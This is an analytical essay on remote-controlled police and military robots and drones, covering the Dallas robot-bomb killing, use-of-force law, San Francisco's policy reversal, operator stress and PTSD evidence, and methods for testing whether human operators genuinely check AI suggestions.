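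Negotiations failed after about two hours, according to The Washington Times (2016). David Brown, the police chief, told CNN (2016) that Johnson had laughed at the police, asked how many officers he had hit and said he wanted to kill more. Johnson also claimed to have planted explosives. Officers then improvised a plan in 15 or 20 minutes, by Brown's estimate. They attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards Johnson and set off the charge, which killed him. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Bomb kill by robot a shift in police use*, thought it was the first time American police had intentionally used a lethal robot.

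Brown approved the plan himself. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* quotes him as saying that he asked how much explosive the officers were using, told them not to bring the building down, and gave no other guidance. Two officers used the explosive device, but Brown didn't say whether they also drove the robot. ExecutiveGov, citing another outlet, reports that police officials discussed the plan with an elected official beforehand. The twelve pages of department training papers released to MuckRock contain no sign that anyone had previously considered arming the robot.

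There is little public evidence of what the officers could see when they set off the charge. The authorities withheld the ballistic reports, negotiation transcripts and other evidence, according to KUT's *Dallas officers who killed July 7 gunman face no charges*. Two students were hiding in the building during the standoff, too frightened to come out, and Brown did not say whether his officers knew about them when they detonated the explosive.

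In January 2018 a grand jury declined to bring charges (KERA News, 2018). CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that the prosecutor said all police shootings must go to a grand jury, so the referral itself doesn't suggest wrongdoing. But a grand jury only decides whether to charge someone with a crime, so other police forces can't learn from its decision whether Dallas should have waited longer.

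### Whose danger counts

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), American courts ask whether police force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or trying to escape. An officer's honest fear does not justify force if a reasonable officer would not have shared it.

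A robot changes the result of this test because one fewer person is in danger. Suppose our search robot opens its door and finds a man holding a dark object, and there is a 30 percent chance that it is a gun and he is about to fire. An officer in the doorway would face a 30 percent chance of being shot at, and a court might well find it reasonable to shoot first. If the robot is in the doorway alone, holding fire endangers only the machine. The operator can't claim self-defence, and so has to justify shooting by pointing to danger to somebody else, such as a hostage or an officer in the corridor.

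Brown defended the Dallas decision by telling reporters that "other options would have exposed the officers to grave danger", according to Good Morning America. That is a strong reason to use the robot instead of storming the corridor, but a weaker reason to use it instead of waiting, since officers behind cover face much less danger.

How many lives a robot saves depends on the alternative. As a hypothetical example, an assault might lead to 0.5 officer deaths on average, using the robot to 0.02, and waiting another hour behind cover to 0.05. The robot would then save 0.48 lives compared with an assault but only 0.03 compared with waiting, and it would almost certainly kill the suspect, who might otherwise have surrendered. But if there is also a 20 percent chance that he will set off a bomb within the hour and kill two people, waiting would lead to 0.45 deaths on average. The case for acting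 in Dallas therefore depends heavily on how seriously the police took Johnson's claim about explosives, and on whether their own charge might have set those explosives off.

Federal courts generally don't require police to choose the least harmful option, as long as their choice is reasonable. Brookings' *Lethal robot marks a shift in policing tactics* argues that once deadly force is justified, police may use it in whatever form is necessary, and predicts that the Dallas decision would stand. It also warns that judging a less clear situation through a robot's camera makes a dangerous encounter more complicated. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to consider everything that led up to the use of force, not only the final moments. That should matter for robots because the important choices, such as ending a negotiation, may come an hour before the operator acts.

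### Does distance lead to restraint?

Supporters of police robots argue that an operator who isn't in danger can wait. ACEP's *Tactical Use of Robots in a Barricaded Suspect* (2020) describes a barricade call in which a robot carried a phone to suspects in a suspected drug house, and they surrendered. In Bellevue, Nebraska, police used a small robot to watch an exit for several hours during a standoff with an armed man, until gunfire disabled it. An officer told Police Magazine that without the robot, the team would probably have been much closer to that doorway. These are plausible examples of restraint, but they come from people with a reason to describe successes.

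Critics reply that distance doesn't remove the pressure. ABC7's *Dallas PD chief defends decision to kill suspect in deadly ambush* reports that Brown said Johnson had "already killed us in a grave way" and that wounded officers had died in surgery. Brown also said that the decision "wasn't an ethical dilemma for me". Anyone deciding in those conditions would feel grief and urgency, even far from the gunman. The Predator crew in the Uruzgan case was in Nevada and still feared for the soldiers on the ground.

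Critics also expect police to use force too often if doing so carries no risk to them. Ryan Calo, a law professor, worries most about weapons that don't kill. In an interview carried by The Verge Today, he imagines officers sending a drone to tase a homeless man who is shouting in a subway station because they don't want to approach him. Calo thinks this would be too convenient, and that operators would lack the situation awareness to judge when force was needed.

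Deliberate killings by police robots are so rare that counting them can't settle the dispute. The closest evidence is on Tasers, which also let officers use force from further away. In a randomised trial with the City of London Police, published in 2019, officers used force about 50% more often on shifts when they carried Tasers, though they seldom fired them. This gives Calo's worry some support, but the researchers thought the sight of a weapon had made encounters more aggressive, and suspects may not react to a robot the same way.

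A direct test would compare similar barricade calls with and without a robot. If police used force in 10 percent of calls without a robot and 7 percent of calls with one (assumed figures), researchers would need about 1,350 calls of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Stockholm's SWAT unit, the heavily armed team that handles the city's most dangerous calls, carried out about 300 high-risk missions in 2006. At that rate the test would take about nine years, so several police departments would have to pool their records.

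### Robots with SWAT teams

Lundberg and Christensen (2007), in *Assessment of Man-portable Robots for Law Enforcement Agencies*, lent a small tracked robot to one of the Stockholm unit's eight teams for five months and then interviewed the two officers who had operated it. The team used it on one live mission, to watch a suspected bomb on a staircase. At that rate, eight teams would use a robot about 20 times a year, although one of the operators thought the unit could use an improved version every week.

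A shortage of people limited the robot's use more than its technology did. The team took it only on missions with at least five officers, about half of all missions, because a smaller group couldn't spare anyone to drive it. The operators thought it would be most useful in negotiations, for carrying a phone or cigarettes to a suspect while its camera showed how he was behaving. They were not interested in arming it with lethal weapons, but soldiers who had tried the same robot were. Two interviews are little evidence, but the contrast fits the different rules on force that soldiers and police work under.

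Some forces use a robot driver from outside the SWAT team. In New Hampshire, bomb technicians take their robot to SWAT calls and drive it themselves, which makes sense if, as Police Magazine reports, inexperienced drivers can take twice as long. An opinion article on Police1 argues that SWAT officers should fly drones inside buildings themselves, while the specialist drone unit watches the outside. A technician will usually handle the machine better, but a SWAT officer is more likely to know which doorway the team is about to use. A force could have a SWAT officer watch the screen while the technician drives, but that takes two people.

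A robot's operator has to exchange information with people who see the building from other positions. Jones and Hinds studied police SWAT teams in the field to help design a system for coordinating robots. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Hank Jones and Pamela Hinds' Extreme Work Teams*, they found that the tactical commander gathers everyone's reports and passes them on in terms that suit each unit's position. For example, "the door on the left" is a different door for a robot in the corridor and for officers facing it from the other end. Hoffman considered the paper's picture of SWAT teamwork somewhat romantic, but agreed that this kind of translation is needed. According to *Soldier Cognitive Processes*, a US Army research report, operators may also have to drive a robot while describing its pictures aloud to leaders who can't see them.

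An officer holding the robot's controls also has no free hand. Mississippi State University's *SWAT Robotics* describes work on voice control to replace hand-held and wrist-mounted devices. Pleva, Juhar and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing English Speech Interface to Jaguar Robot for SWAT Training*, found that a few officers from Starkville, Mississippi, could control some of a robot's extra functions by voice in a mock two-bedroom apartment after a short introduction. Voice control may be adequate for switching on a light, but officers should not use it to fire a weapon, because a shouted word or a gunshot could confuse the software.

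*Discoveries from integrating robots into SWAT team training exercises* (Bethel, Carruth and Garrison, 2012) describes two field evaluations that tried a robot in two positions, ahead of the officers and behind them. Officers preferred the robot to enter first, and said they felt less stressed and found it more trustworthy and helpful than when it followed them. The results concern how officers felt, so they don't show whether the team made fewer mistakes.

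In *Human-Robot Interaction with Drones and Drone Swarms in Law Enforcement Clearing Operations*, Stone, Schnieders and colleagues measured mistakes. Fourteen people with police experience each searched a one-storey building both alone and with a small drone that someone else flew on their instructions.

| | Without the drone | With the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to search | 109.5 s | 215.6 s |
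| People missed, armed or civilian | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The drone doubled the search time, partly because it was hard to fly through doorways and partly because each instruction had to go through its pilot. The number of people missed differed by two, which could easily be chance. The claim that the drone improved situation awareness is also weak, because it rests on a single questionnaire item, the quality of information. The reported p-value of 0.027 for that item appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.055.

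In a second experiment, participants watched recorded video from either one drone or three. In 35 of 40 viewings, they correctly identified both whether a target was present and where it was. Accuracy did not clearly differ between one feed and three, but participants found three more demanding. Stone and colleagues conclude that a swarm makes the search faster, but nobody searched a building with one, so the time saving is untested.

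### San Francisco's vote and reversal

San Francisco had to decide about armed robots because a 2021 California law requires elected local bodies to approve police policies on military equipment. An early draft of the city's policy barred police from using robots as force against anyone. The police replaced that sentence with one allowing deadly force when the risk to the lives of the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other available option.

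On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors approved an amended version by eight votes to three. Only a few senior officers could authorise lethal force by a robot, and only after trying other methods or concluding that they would not work. The police said they had no plans to fit guns to robots but might use explosive charges in extreme cases. A week later, after protests, the board barred lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. It does not appear to have revived the lethal option since.

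The amended text left a large gap, because a senior officer could have "concluded", without trying to negotiate, that negotiation would fail. It also didn't distinguish danger that officers couldn't avoid from danger they would face only by advancing, although the whole argument for the robot depends on that difference. A complete ban, however, would leave police without the robot if a gunman were killing hostages behind a door that no officer could reach. Supporters of a ban have to accept that consequence, but they can argue that police would be tempted to claim such an emergency much more often than one occurred.

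As of 2026, the United States had no general statute on armed police robots, and the rules were stricter for drones than for ground robots. A 2018 federal law bars people from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but its law does not prohibit non-lethal ones. Neither law covers a tracked robot like the one in Dallas. A police department without a local policy would have to rely on its ordinary rules for deadly force, which assume that an officer is present.

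### Drones sent ahead of officers

Police use unarmed drones far more often than armed robots. The police department in Chula Vista, California, began sending them to emergency calls ahead of patrol cars in 2018. The pilot works from a control room and tells officers what the camera shows. In one call that the department has often described, a man reported to have a gun turned out to be holding a cigarette lighter. Officers who learn on the way that a person has no gun are less likely to arrive with their weapons drawn.

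The same arrangement can make a mistake worse. If the pilot says "gun" when the picture shows only a dark object, officers may arrive already believing it, as the helicopter crews did at Uruzgan. The pilot should describe what is visible and how clearly, for example "dark object in his right hand, can't see what it is", which takes about two seconds longer to say than "gun". The pilot should also send the video to the officers' supervisor.

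FAA rules for small drones normally allow a pilot to fly only one at a time, though a police force can apply for a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules for longer flights that would let one person oversee several highly automated drones. These rules cover airspace, so they don't limit how many drones a pilot can fly inside a building, where three video feeds made the task harder for the officers in Stone and colleagues' study. Fan-out is also a poor guide to how many drones a pilot should watch, because a drone can circle unaided for ten minutes, but a man on its camera can raise a gun in one second. A pilot could reasonably supervise several drones on their way to calls, but should watch only one when officers may act on what it shows.

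### A procedure for a barricade call

The proposed procedure below is for a call in which an armed man has shut himself in a flat and the police have a robot outside. The robot starts unarmed. The procedure covers tear gas as well as lethal force, since gas can also injure people and may spread to the neighbours.

1. The incident commander names one person who may approve force. It can't be the robot's operator or the negotiator, who both have other work to do. In Stockholm even a distraction such as a stun grenade needed the police chief's approval. The operator may refuse an order that looks unlawful.
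2. The approver says aloud who is likely to be hurt, how, and how soon, if the robot does nothing. Damage to the robot doesn't count, and neither does danger that officers can avoid by staying behind cover. If the approver can't name anyone, the team keeps negotiating.
3. The team tries less harmful options, or records why each would fail. It can send in a phone, keep watch through the robot's camera or wait for a relief team. It shouldn't expect too much of distractions. In a Stockholm exercise with a painfully loud siren, the officer playing the hostage taker still managed to shoot at the police.
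4. One officer has no task except finding bystanders. This officer checks who lives in the flat, telephones the neighbours and asks the negotiator about voices in the background. The team treats any room it hasn't checked as occupied, including those on the other side of the walls.
5. The operator checks the link by turning the camera and confirming that the picture moves. The robot in Dallas was of a type that can run by radio or cable, and Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* warns that skilled hackers can intercept or alter wireless commands. A cable is therefore safer if it won't snag. If the link fails, the weapon must stay safe.
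6. Everyone on the radio channel learns one abort word, which nobody uses for anything else. Approval takes a named person, but anyone can abort, including the negotiator who has just heard the man agree to come out.
7. The approver and the operator look at the same live picture, and the operator describes it. Approval lasts one minute. It ends sooner if the man puts down his weapon, moves out of view or is joined by someone else.
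8. The operator counts down from five before acting. If the abort word takes a second to say, the operator a second to react and the command half a second to arrive, anyone who speaks in the last two and a half seconds may be too late.
9. Medics go in as soon as it is safe. Investigators from outside the force receive the video, the radio recording and the log of approvals.

If a gunman is already shooting hostages, there is no time for all nine steps. The approver should go straight to checking the danger, the bystanders and the link, and the abort word still applies. In Dallas, the police negotiated for about two hours, so one officer could have been looking for the students from the beginning.

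## Protecting operators' judgement from stress, fatigue and lasting harm

In a barricade call, the person who approves force may be frightened for a colleague, ten hours into a shift, or still thinking about the last man they watched die. Acute stress lasts minutes and affects the decision at hand. Fatigue builds up over a shift and over weeks of poor sleep. Lasting harm, such as post-traumatic stress, continues after the operator leaves the console. Each can make the others worse, but they need different remedies because they act over different timescales. An appointment with a psychologist next month, for example, can't help an operator decide now whether to fire.

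### Stress during a decision

People under acute stress take in less of what is in front of them. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues people use, starting with those least central to the task. This can help if the lost cues don't matter. An operator who stops hearing chatter in the van may see a man behind a door more clearly, but may also focus only on the man's hands and miss a child beside him.

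Stressed people also consider fewer options. The psychologist Giora Keinan gave students multiple-choice problems while some of them expected electric shocks. The students expecting shocks more often answered before they had seen all the options, and they went through the options less systematically.

Once people have settled on an answer, they may fit later evidence to it. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The captain fired, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner. The Navy's investigators blamed stress in part, and thought crew members had unconsciously matched the data to the attack they expected.

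Evidence from robot operators is much thinner. *Stress Among UAV Operators* (2014) reported that a search of a psychology database had found only one published experiment on stress and drone pilots. Researchers have measured workload far more often, but people can be busy without being afraid. In *The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control* (2010), Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues staged an infantry assault with airsoft guns. With a joystick, the robot's operator spent 70 percent of the mission steering. When the robot chose its own actions by following what the squad did, he spent only 10 percent of the mission monitoring it and reported much less mental demand and time pressure. The test had only one operator, and he was in no danger.

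The closest evidence on how danger affects a decision to shoot comes from police officers. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had Dutch officers respond to suspects on a video screen. When a device could fire plastic pellets back at them, the officers reacted faster and more often shot suspects who were surrendering. A remote operator doesn't face that threat and should make fewer such mistakes, but can still fear for other people, as the Predator crew did at Uruzgan.

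Killing from a distance is also emotional for many operators. In a US Air Force study reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 74 percent of the drone pilots interviewed described an emotional reaction to their first strike. Pilots who had flown in combat before were about as likely to have one. The interviews concern what pilots felt, so they don't show whether the emotion made their decisions worse.

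### Fatigue over shifts and weeks

Sleep researchers have shown that after about 17 hours awake, people do some tasks as badly as they would with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. People who sleep six hours a night for two weeks get steadily worse at tests of attention but hardly feel any sleepier. When a commander asks tired operators whether they are fit to continue, they will therefore often say yes because they wrongly believe they are.

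Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, compared two surveys of the US Air Force crews who fly Predator and Reaper drones. About 20 percent of the 670 people surveyed in 2010 reported high distress, compared with 10.7 percent of the 1,094 surveyed in 2012. An estimated 39 percent of eligible crew members took part in the first survey and 49 percent in the second. Both times, crews named staff shortages, rotating shifts and long hours among their main sources of stress, ahead of combat. These answers may understate the effect of combat, because someone who works nights every month and has once seen a bystander die may still name night shifts as the main source of stress.

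*An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) apparently uses the same 2012 survey and gives more detail on schedules. About 39 percent of crew members worked more than 50 hours a week, half worked evenings or nights, and 63 percent changed shift every 30 or 60 days. Only 16 percent worked 12-hour shifts, although *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review by Chinese military doctors (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), describes such shifts as typical. Even among people without symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, 32 percent had at least moderate trouble sleeping and 12 percent had trouble concentrating. The survey had no comparison group for sleep, so drone crews may sleep no worse than other people who work nights.

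British crews have similar complaints, most often about the timing of their work and their shift patterns, according to *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (2019). About 70 percent said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning, although the crews were at no greater risk of mental health problems than other British military groups.

Drone crews also move between combat and home every day, which they named in the 2010 survey as another main source of stress. A soldier returning from a deployment usually has days or weeks to adjust, but a drone pilot may have only the drive home. Seth Norrholm, a psychiatry researcher, told Army Times (*DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots*, 2026) that the armed services have tried to separate combat and home more clearly to prevent "psychological whiplash". The long-term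 effects are still poorly understood. Going home also lets crews see their families and sleep in their own beds, so keeping them on base might do more harm than good.

### Measured rates of post-traumatic stress

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves unwanted memories of a terrible event, avoidance of reminders, and symptoms such as jumpiness or broken sleep. These last more than a month and cause serious distress or disrupt a person's life.

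The Air Force surveys measured PTSD with a questionnaire. *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, by Wood, Chappelle and colleagues, added clinical interviews. A study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, summarised in Psychiatric News (2013), counted diagnoses in Air Force medical records. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) did the same for enlisted soldiers.

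| Drone personnel | Measure | Rate of PTSD | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 Air Force crew, 2010 | Questionnaire score of 50 or more | 5% | 2% of non-combat airmen at the same bases; 12–17% of soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan |
| 1,084 Air Force crew, 2012 | Same score | 1.6% | Same soldiers |
| The same 1,084 | Full pattern of symptoms | 4.3% | 10–18% of troops back from deployment |
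| 85 Air Force operators | Clinical interview | No current cases due to remote warfare | None |
| 709 Air Force drone pilots, 2003–2011 | Diagnosis | Under 1% | No significant difference from 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft |
| 2,856 Army operators, 2012–2014 | Diagnosis | 3.3% | 6.9% of other enlisted soldiers |

The PTSD rate in the 2012 survey depends heavily on the scoring rule. When both surveys are scored by the same rule, the rate fell from 5 percent in 2010 to 1.6 percent in 2012. After the first survey, the Air Force placed psychologists with security clearances in drone units, which may have helped. But the survey also moved from paper to the web, and the share of respondents with more than two years on station fell from 64 to 42 percent. Longer service was associated with a higher risk of PTSD, so the second group would probably have shown a lower rate anyway.

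The difference from ground troops is fairly convincing. Even if the half of Air Force crew members who didn't answer in 2012 had PTSD symptoms twice as often as those who did, the overall rate would be about 6.5 percent, still well below 10 percent. In the Army study, the operators' risk was 34 percent lower after adjustment for differences such as age and combat experience, but the study compared them with the rest of the enlisted Army, including mechanics and cooks, rather than with infantry alone.

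The evidence is less clear on how drone crews compare with the crews of ordinary aircraft. Norrholm's 2023 review concluded that drone crews have more psychiatric symptoms in general, but Otto and Webber found no significant difference in diagnoses. Both could be right if drone crews have more symptoms that never lead to a diagnosis.

### Under-reporting

Military pilots have a reason to hide symptoms, because a diagnosis can stop them flying. Civilian pilots have a similar worry. Midwest Flyer's *The Aviation Elephant in the Room* cites a survey of 3,765 pilots in which 56 percent had avoided seeking healthcare because it might affect their medical examination. In the Army study, drone operators were 35 percent less likely than other soldiers to be screened for PTSD, which could partly explain their lower rate of diagnosis. But the operators who were screened scored about the same as other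 soldiers.

The gap between a PTSD rate of 4.3 percent in an anonymous survey and under 1 percent in medical records is a poor measure of concealment. The records covered only pilots, while half the people in the survey were enlisted crew who operate the sensors or coordinate intelligence. Questionnaires also produce false positives. If 2 percent of crew members had PTSD, and the questionnaire caught 80 percent of them but wrongly flagged 3 percent of the rest (assumed figures), about 4.5 percent would appear to have it. The interviews don't settle the true rate either, because finding no cases among 85 people is consistent with a rate of up to about 4 percent.

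Only 27 percent of the special operations crews answered the 2012 survey, compared with 57 percent in the Air Force's main combat command. If these crews carry out more strikes, the survey may have missed many of the people most at risk. IMEG, a British medical expert group, found no strong evidence that drone crews have more diagnosed disorders than other Royal Air Force personnel, but it warned that illness may appear later. It recommended a follow-up study that would include suicide among its outcomes.

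Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study the mental health of drone pilots and image analysts and compare it with that of conventional aircraft crews. The report is due by the end of December 2026. It will be most useful if clinicians interview a random sample in confidence, because another count of medical records would miss everyone who avoids doctors.

### Moral injury and close video

Moral injury is lasting distress that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Air University, the US Air Force's college, quotes a similar definition from the National Center for PTSD. The distress can also follow when people feel betrayed by leaders. Moral injury doesn't require fear, so an operator who was never in danger may feel unbearable guilt without having PTSD.

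Xue and colleagues argue that remote operators often fail to qualify for a PTSD diagnosis because they were not in danger themselves. However, under the current American criteria, watching video of traumatic events counts as exposure to trauma if it is part of the job.

Drone crews have lower rates of PTSD than ground troops, which supports the view that distance protects operators. People who believe that video harms operators point to what the crews see. According to Norrholm, crews may watch a man eat with his family and play football for weeks before being ordered to kill him. *The War You Never Leave*, a 2025 feature, adds that they have to keep watching after the strike, as people carry away bleeding survivors and wrap the dead in blankets. Pilots of crewed aircraft, by contrast, leave as soon as they can, according to Otto, who is quoted in Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*.

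Some kinds of event seem to harm operators much more than others. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, surveyed 715 drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event, and 6.15 percent had the symptoms of PTSD. The odds were higher for those who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders or had felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death. Similarly, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, found that among about 370 people, moral injury was most strongly linked to harm to non-combatants and a feeling of responsibility. People with more support from leaders tended to feel less betrayed.

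Both studies surveyed people at one time, so they can't establish cause. People who are already distressed may remember more deaths, and those who suffered most may have left the service. Still, I think the two sides are largely answering different questions. Being out of danger probably protects crews compared with soldiers under fire, but it doesn't protect an operator who believes they helped to kill a child. An average across all crews hides the distress of such operators because many crew members rarely or never fire.

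The review by Xue and colleagues also reports that crews who fire weapons feel more guilt than those who only watch. This is plausible, but one of the two studies the review cites is the Army study, which put all drone operators in a single category and so could not compare the two groups.

### Ukrainian operators under attack

American drone crews usually work far from any enemy, but many Ukrainian operators are within reach of the people they attack, and Russian forces treat them as priority targets. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade, which it doesn't name, lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. That is an extreme case rather than a typical week, and "lost" may include the wounded. Evacuating a wounded soldier can take one to three days.

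An operator in a dugout near the front therefore has to judge a target while in danger. If the Dutch police results carry over, that operator will be quicker to fire and more likely to attack someone who is surrendering. Watching a screen also leaves the operator less attention for the sky.

Ukraine is trying to move its drone pilots farther from the front. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relaying a 2026 Business Insider report, describes satellite links that let them fly drones from hundreds of kilometres away. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said pilots could work anywhere with a stable internet connection. But other soldiers still have to carry the drones forward, fit the explosives and launch them. Units that rely on ordinary radio links also move their pilots back when they can, even if this makes the drones less effective.

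Moving a drone pilot to Lviv protects the pilot but not the ground crew. The pilot may still see the colleagues who launched the drone come under attack, and guilt could replace fear. PTSD rates among American drone crews are a poor guide to how these operators will fare, because no enemy was hunting the American crews. Xue and colleagues cite research that found complex PTSD, a form that also damages self-image and relationships, in 21.5 percent of Ukrainian personnel exposed to combat. That figure covers combat personnel in general, so it doesn't show whether drone operators do better or worse.

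### Measures to protect operators

Limits on working hours have the best support. In the 2012 survey, crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week were about 2.4 times as likely to have the symptoms of PTSD, and the 2019 survey also found a link. The 2012 estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no real difference to five times the risk, and the link was no longer statistically clear once the analysis included every other factor. Nobody has tested the effect of assigning crews to shorter hours, and busy squadrons may also see more deaths, which could explain some of the link. But the research on sleep would justify a limit even if long hours had no effect on PTSD, because tired operators make more mistakes.

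A limit on working hours only works if there are enough crews. Keeping a drone in the air around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes 3.4 crews working 50 hours each or 4.2 working 40, not counting leave or training. If the Air Force cut the week from 50 hours to 40 without hiring a quarter more crews or flying fewer missions, it would worsen the staff shortage that crews already complain about. Short breaks are cheaper, and drone units could adopt a rule like that of British air traffic controllers, who normally work no more than two hours before a half-hour break.

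After a strike, a fresh crew could take over watching the site. This would spare the crew that fired from seeing the worst images, and people who didn't fire may count the dead more impartially. This kind of handover appears to be untested. The new crew won't know where people were standing before the strike, so the two crews should overlap for a few minutes. The first crew should still be told the result later, because operators can't learn from mistakes they never hear about.

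Debriefing can mean a review of the decision or a psychological session. A decision review covers what the crew saw and what it missed, and every unit should hold one. In psychological debriefing, people talk through their feelings soon after a traumatic event, and the evidence for it is mixed. A Cochrane review, which pooled trials mostly of accident victims and hospital patients, found that a single session did not prevent PTSD. In one trial, it seemed to make people worse. But in a trial with American soldiers returning from Iraq, a structured group session reduced later symptoms among those who had seen the most combat. Colon Rivera and colleagues recommend specialised debriefings for drone crews after harm to non-combatants, but did not test them. I would offer such sessions without making them compulsory.

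Selecting resilient people is hard. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 applicants would later develop PTSD, and that a test catches 70 percent of them but also flags 20 percent of the others. The Air Force would reject 220 people to avoid 28 cases. Real tests may do worse. British researchers who screened troops before the Iraq war found that the results would have been little help in predicting PTSD. Selection is more useful for skills an employer can test directly, such as staying accurate on a night shift.

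Operators should also be able to hand over a decision without penalty. This too appears to be untested with drone crews. It needs a relief operator who is already following the same video, since a newcomer would need time to understand the scene. The operator says an agreed phrase, the relief takes the controls, and the unit keeps the handover out of the operator's performance record. If no relief is available, the crew holds fire. The handover has to happen before launch, because nobody should change places during the 25 seconds when the sensor operator is guiding a missile.

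An operator who hands over the controls shouldn't have to explain exhaustion or distress, but must report any doubts about the target to the relief operator and the commander. Otherwise, a commander could keep replacing operators until one of them agreed to fire.

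## Testing whether the oversight works and assigning responsibility

A rested operator with good support may still approve suggestions without looking at them, and counting approvals won't reveal this. If 99 percent of the software's suggestions are right, a careful operator might approve 99 percent of them, but so might an operator who presses "approve" almost every time without checking.

Telling the two apart requires knowing which suggestions were wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct suggestions that the operator rejects. The table compares four hypothetical operators who each judge 10,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong.

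| Operator | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Approved overall | Ability to tell them apart (d′) | Leaning towards yes (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 99.0% | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Inattentive | 1 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 99.0% | 0 | 2.3 |
| Suspicious | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 89.2% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Trusting | 60 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 98.4% | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to people who monitor AI systems. The formulas are

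d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve. For example, 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 1 percent becomes −2.33. A d′ of zero means that the operator can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones. A positive c means that the operator wants strong evidence before saying no. (Some studies count the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

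The suspicious and trusting operators are equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The suspicious operator approves 30 fewer wrong suggestions but rejects 891 more right ones, so is the better choice only if a wrong approval does more than about 30 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That is plausible for a missile strike, but not for a label on a cupboard.

Operators can sensibly lean somewhat towards yes when the software is usually right. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), people should be readier to see a threat when a detection system has raised an alert, and readier to dismiss one when it hasn't. Agreeing with the software is therefore not a sign of carelessness by itself, but a d′ near zero is.

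### Inserting cases with known answers

During live work, nobody knows which suggestions are wrong, and real errors may be too rare to collect. If one suggestion in 100 is wrong, a reviewer would have to recheck about 6,000 to find 60 errors. Inserting wrong suggestions on purpose is quicker. Airports already test screeners this way with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener which were fake.

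Suppose an operator receives 60 wrong suggestions and rejects them all. If the true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of rejecting all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. The miss rate is therefore probably below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of cases, gives nearly the same answer (3/60 = 5 percent). It works only when there are no misses. With one miss in 60, the upper limit rises to nearly 8 percent.

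A perfect score also makes d′ infinite. To avoid this, *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 100 percent with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. For 60 cases, this gives 99.2 percent.

An organisation needs 300 test cases without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, which takes 150 shifts for an operator who gets two cases per shift. Pooling results from 20 operators with three cases each is faster, but an operator who misses 30 percent of errors would still catch all three about a third of the time.

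The result applies only to errors like the inserted ones. If every test shows a man holding a rifle in plain view, a perfect score is little evidence that the operator would notice an arm half hidden behind a desk. The best test cases are copies of mistakes the software has made. The tests also have to include some correct suggestions, or an operator could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

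Tests should also be given under the normal workload, including in the middle of a surge and after a long quiet spell. Errors are easier to miss when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. Frequent tests make errors less rare, so they probably keep operators more alert while the tests continue. An organisation that tests for a month and then stops will therefore have measured a lower miss rate than operators will have afterwards.

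Above all, an operator's answer to a test must never reach a real robot. The software should reveal that the request was a test as soon as the operator answers, before a colleague can act on the answer, and should withdraw the test if a real request arrives. For military force, tests should take place when people review proposed targets, well before an attack. An operator who believes for even a few seconds that they have approved someone's death may be distressed. Operators should know in advance that some requests will be tests, but not which ones.

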